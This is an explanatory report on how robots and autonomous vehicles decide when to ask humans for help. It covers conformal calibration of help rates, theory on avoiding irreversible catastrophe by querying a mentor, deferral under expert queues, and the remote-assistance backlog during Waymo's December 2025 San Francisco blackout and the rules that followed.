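A better predictor reduces the need for help more than a better rule does. As Lidard and colleagues improved the network that predicts which hallway the other car will take, the success rate without help rose from 59% to 68% and then to 100%, and RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero.

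When a task takes several steps, the limit on how often the robot asks for help becomes looser. A wrong action takes the robot into situations that the calibration cases don't cover, where it may ask more than expected. The guaranteed limit on the help rate is therefore the sum of the limit on wrong actions and the calibrated limit on asking. A designer who allows 15% wrong actions and wants the robot to ask for help in at most 40% of tasks has to calibrate for a help rate of 25%.

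### When the calibration cases stop being representative

The counting argument requires the new case to be interchangeable with the old ones, but successive steps of one journey are not. *ENCP* (2026) tested standard conformal prediction on a simulated agent that follows written directions through unfamiliar buildings. The set contained the correct move only 85% of the time with a target of 90%, and only 61% with a target of 70%. The paper's own method, which adjusts for differences between episodes, reached 96% and 90% for the same targets. It overshoots because its sets are large. At the 90% target they averaged 6.7 moves, compared with 2.6 for the standard method, and larger sets lead to more questions for the human.

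The same paper measured how much asking helped. The agent asked whenever its set was larger than some limit, and the simulator then supplied the correct move.

| Asks when the set has | Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

When the controller rarely asks for help, each additional percentage point in its asking rate raises its success rate by about 0.9 points. At the highest asking rates, the gain falls to about 0.2 points. The helper in this test never makes a mistake, so the gains would be smaller with a real operator.

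Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dispense with the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Their controller has a dial λ for how boldly it acts, and this could also govern when it switches to a safe backup. After each step it updates

λ ← λ + η(ε − loss),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, ε is the acceptable average and η is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers the dial by 0.095 and each step without loss raises it by 0.005, so the controller needs 19 good steps to regain its former boldness. The average loss approaches ε or less for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof only requires that some setting of the dial is cautious enough to keep the loss low within a fixed number of steps.

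This method suits losses that are frequent and small, such as passing a pedestrian a little too closely. The controller becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first loss is a collision. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on recordings of pedestrians at a university, and when they set η too low, the simulated robot reacted too slowly and hit people.

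Vision-language-action models raise another difficulty because their uncertainty is about motor commands, not a handful of options that a person could choose from. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to decide from the sequence of token uncertainties when such a robot should request help. Training worked best with detailed labels, and the paper concludes that conformal prediction is useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the statistical approach but calibrates the threshold on complete attempts at a task, so it controls the rate of failed tasks and nobody has to decide which individual motions were correct.

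Other methods try to reduce how often the robot asks by improving the scores. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation* lists several descendants of KnowNo, including one that has the language model reason more carefully before calibration and one that fine-tunes it to produce smaller sets. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separately estimates what the person wants and what the robot's policy is about to do, which a single confidence score mixes together. Suppose someone asks a robot to insert a block into a hole, and there are two holes. Every plan the robot generates may use the right-hand hole even if the person wants the left. Estimating the two separately lowered the help rate, and the sets still usually contained the correct answer.

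### Mistakes that can't be undone

Even an error rate of 0.1% is too high if a single error is catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this case mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of surviving that round, and the payoffs are multiplied because the agent must survive every round.

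The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's own. The agent can learn only from the mentor because it never sees the payoffs. In reality, one observes whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

An assumption called local generalization makes learning possible. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds at most L times the distance between the two situations to the risk. With L = 0.02 per metre, an action that the mentor chose half a metre away adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

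Even so, the first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Regret near 1 means that the agent almost certainly suffers a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prevent this in the worst case, the agent must keep asking at a steady rate for ever.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half of the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000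 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving them all is roughly one in 80,000.

The second theorem gives a positive result, assuming that the mentor's behaviour is learnable, meaning it belongs to a known family of rules that isn't too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. The family of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than d" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of d makes the controller brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. The rules in the negative proof can give any answer in any section, so their VC dimension grows without limit. For families with a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. This condition isn't needed if the family is also finite under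 a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, but the braking family's Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines two safeguards:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate rule, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the answers. This makes wrong actions rare.
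- Before acting, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none close enough, it asks. This limits the risk of any wrong action that remains.

The second safeguard depends on how unfamiliar the situation is, given the proposed action, and not on the spread of the action distribution. The agent has to ask if the mentor hasn't taken that action in a similar situation, even if the agent is completely confident. If the mentor has, the agent may go ahead, even if it was undecided between two actions.

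The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one approaches 95% in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding an application if nobody can supervise it almost perfectly.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only has to survive could often do so by standing still. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the theory to Markov decision processes, where the agent also has to earn reward. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can't safely learn by trying one, because the result is permanent, but it can solve the problem by asking the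 mentor a single question.

Earlier theory often avoided the issue through its definition of regret. If regret compares the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reaches, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state but follows its own path. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that enters Hell at the start with probability p has an average regret of about p per step, which can go to zero only if p does.

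They prove that it does, and that the share of steps on which the agent asks a question also goes to zero. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because its path through the states stays close to the mentor's.

The theory's assumptions exclude most real machines. The agent must observe the full state, so the theory doesn't cover cases such as a cyclist hidden behind a van. The agent must also know the family of rules that the mentor's behaviour belongs to, and the mentor must answer at once. Finally, the agent needs a perfect measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

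An agent can also be extremely slow to become independent. If n numbers describe the state, the share of steps in which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, an agent with one such number asks in about 3% of a million steps. With ten numbers it asks in 53% of them, and reducing this to 10% takes 10²² steps, or about 30 trillion years at ten decisions a second. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as only barely good enough and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Much of the slowness comes from starting with no data, and they expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help considerably.

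### Experts with limited time

All of these methods treat a question as the same burden whenever the machine asks it, but a question is a greater burden on an expert who already has ten cases waiting than on an idle one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that receives a sequence of cases and either answers each one itself or sends it to a queue for human experts. The paper belongs to a field called learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule from data. According to Saketos and colleagues, the field's founding papers trained the rule and the prediction model together on a fixed set of labelled examples.

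Their best policy has the same form as the cost rule at the start of this section. It defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the delay that one more case causes for the cases behind it. Suppose an error costs 100 units, a review costs 5, each waiting case costs 1 unit per round, and the experts finish a case in half of the rounds. In the final round, when no later cases will join the queue, their formulas give a marginal cost of 6 with an empty queue and 26 with ten cases waiting. A case with a 20% chance of error has an expected error cost of 20, so the system should defer it if the queue is empty and answer it itself if ten cases are waiting.

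The system also has to learn how reliable its own confidence is, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If a few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, it may stop deferring such cases and never get the feedback needed to correct a mistaken estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence. It defers many cases at first and fewer as the reviews come in, though it also defers fewer when the queue is long. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases if every confidence level is clearly on one side of the threshold, and with the square root in the worst case.

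The algorithm was tested on mathematical and medical questions, not machines. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when cases arrived faster than the experts could handle them, and none when the experts could clear each case before the next arrived.

The model assumes that each case is independent of the last, apart from the queue, but a robot's response to one situation determines the next. One way to account for this is to train the deferral rule by reinforcement learning, as Trinh and colleagues did for the CoinRun player that had to decide when to call an expert. The model also assumes that experts are always right. Two other papers from late 2026 drop that assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose reliability changes over time, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) deals with systems that learn to correct an expert's answer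 instead of just following it.

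## What happens when vehicles hand decisions to people

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, already programs its driverless cars to request advice from a remote worker in some unclear situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and so many cars sent requests at once that some stood in traffic waiting for a reply.

### Takeover, advice and remote driving

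The time a person has to respond depends on whether they sit in the vehicle, advise it from an office or drive it from there.

Level 2 driver-assistance systems can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the car continuously and be ready to take control at any moment, as Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Level 3 systems let the driver look away but still require them to take over on request. The car keeps moving during the handover, so it travels farther when the driver responds slowly. Suppose an attentive driver takes over in 2 seconds and one who is reading a message needs 8. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 60 metres before the attentive driver takes over and 240 before the distracted one does. The distracted driver also has to work out what is happening before choosing what to do.

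Some failures leave a person almost no time to take over. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that crashed into a street sign in 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. Even an attentive person in the driver's seat might not have prevented that crash.

A vehicle that gets remote advice keeps driving itself, so the human can take longer to respond. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only supply information, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car resolves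 most of its questions before anyone replies. The car has to avoid collisions without help because an answer would come too late.

Remote driving tolerates much less delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' letters, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 8.7 metres at 65 miles per hour, but only 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. The car must be stationary when the operator takes control and can't exceed 10 miles per hour.

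Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. According to the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All the companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it is less able to check an answer about something it failed to interpret, which is often the reason for the request.

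### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut followed a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply before crossing.

The table combines times from Waymo's filing with times from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

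| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
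| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a burning building; a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, though some news reports described it as 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that the company knew of two more that first responders had moved. City records show that first responders moved a car at least four times.

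San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles on the afternoon and evening of a power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

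Early on, experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, instead attributed the delays to a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, which had slowed the replies, although the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

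Waymo is trying to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark a region as having a power outage, so that its cars attribute dark signals there to the outage and cross more decisively. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes should shorten the queue of requests, but they remove a human check from many cars at once. If the new rule is wrong for some kind of junction, every car in the region may make the same mistake.

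Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in comments reported by Fortune. In his view, the cars' software had not failed, but Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. Waymo's own timeline supports his view that it suspended service too late, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo's inability to help so many cars is harder to separate from the software, because the software's rule for requesting confirmation created the workload. Suspending rides didn't clear the streets immediately, because the cars still had to park or drive back to their depots.

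### How one event fills the queue

A remote team can fall behind quickly. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's operation.

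The backlog can't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 cars and each moving car requests help once every ten minutes on average. The queue levels off when about 600 cars are stopped and waiting, because the 400 still moving send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can clear.

On an ordinary day, the same team would seem large enough. If each of the 1,000 cars independently has a 3% chance of asking for help in any given minute, the operators receive an average of 30 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 5.4. They receive more than 40 in only about 3% of minutes, and they soon catch up. A minute with 100 requests would be 13 standard deviations above the average, which effectively never happens. But a blackout can raise every car's chance of asking to 10% at the same time, which raises the average to 100 requests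 a minute.

A request threshold tuned on ordinary days can therefore fail even if it suits each car on its own. In the example, the wait for an answer rises from seconds to 15 minutes, so a threshold that ignores the queue makes cars send far too many requests. Raising the threshold as the queue grows would help only if the cars can cross safely without advice. If they can't, the operator has to keep them out of the area.

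Doubling the team to 40 operators would still leave the backlog growing by 20 requests a minute at first, and the extra operators would have little to do on most days. With the original team, the backlog would stop growing if requests fell from 100 a minute to below 40. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary, although it can also bring in more staff.

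The order in which remote staff answer requests also affects delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer the car at the back of a line first, it still can't move, and it may need to send another request once the road clears. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also says that remote staff may have replied, but that the cars rejected every suggestion.

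### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a sensible fallback if the vehicle can leave the flow of traffic first. A truck that pulls off a freeway can wait an hour for advice without obstructing anyone. A car that stops in a quiet street may also do little harm if other drivers can see it and go around it. On a fast road, a car stopped in a travel lane can cause a crash.

Stopping at a junction can protect a car's passengers while putting other people at risk. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late on 20 December shows that a car can do serious harm without hitting anything. Training and testing often miss this kind of harm; a simulator that counts only collisions, for example, would give a perfect safety score to a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance.

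A "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue driving. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should set a minimum requirement for what qualifies. Under Smith's proposed reading, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help counts as Level 4, meaning it needs no human to take over. A car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3.

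The risk also depends on how many vehicles stop. Drivers can go round one stationary car, but ten stationary cars can close a junction, and an earthquake could stop hundreds on the routes that fire crews need. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that, after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. The remote link might also fail in an earthquake, so a plan that depends on faster replies from remote staff would not be enough.

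Continuing to drive is not always safer than stopping. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents. In one, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then issued a software recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Making cars bolder to reduce needless stops may increase errors of this kind.

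### What companies disclose about remote staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants were free, they could answer simultaneous requests from 829 cars in about six minutes. In practice, Waymo trains assistants for particular kinds of request, and the rest of the fleet needs them too. A car crossing a blacked-out city may also ask again at the next dark signal.

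The table shows what five companies told Senator Markey. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way, excluding any wait for a free operator.

| Company | May remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, though trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
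| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

The senator's report criticizes Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. An extra tenth of a second matters little for remote advice compared with the minutes that cars spent waiting in December. A separate concern is whether those assistants know US traffic rules well enough. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence and trains them in the road rules of the cities it serves.

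How often the cars ask for help would be a more useful figure, but all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose it. Waymo argues that the raw number means little because its cars resolve most requests themselves. But outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the staff could handle unless they know how many requests need a human and how long each one takes.

San Francisco's supervisors had little more success getting information from Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo apologized, and its representative admitted that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company had set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But SFCTA, the county's transport authority, records that Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more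 capacity for emergencies.

### Further incidents and new rules

Driverless cars continued to block roads in 2026. On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and obstructed traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. Remote advisers cannot recharge a car, so an operator also needs people who can reach it.

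On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams at flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This time, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but one still blocked a flooded junction.

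California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the staff who answer must know the vehicle's situation. Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. Regulators can now order a company to reduce its fleet, area or hours; before, they could only suspend or revoke its permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that local emergency officials can send electronic orders that close an area to the vehicles.

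Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists requirements for licensing and emergency response plans, along with stronger oversight of fleets. San Francisco had asked California's regulators for similar plans, with stricter requirements for larger fleets and joint exercises to test the plans.

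California's 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to a car's request for advice. The state also requires companies to report "immobilizations", which it defines as stops in a travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, gets an answer and drives on doesn't meet that definition. Over 96% of Waymo's long stops during the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so companies would not have to report stops like these.
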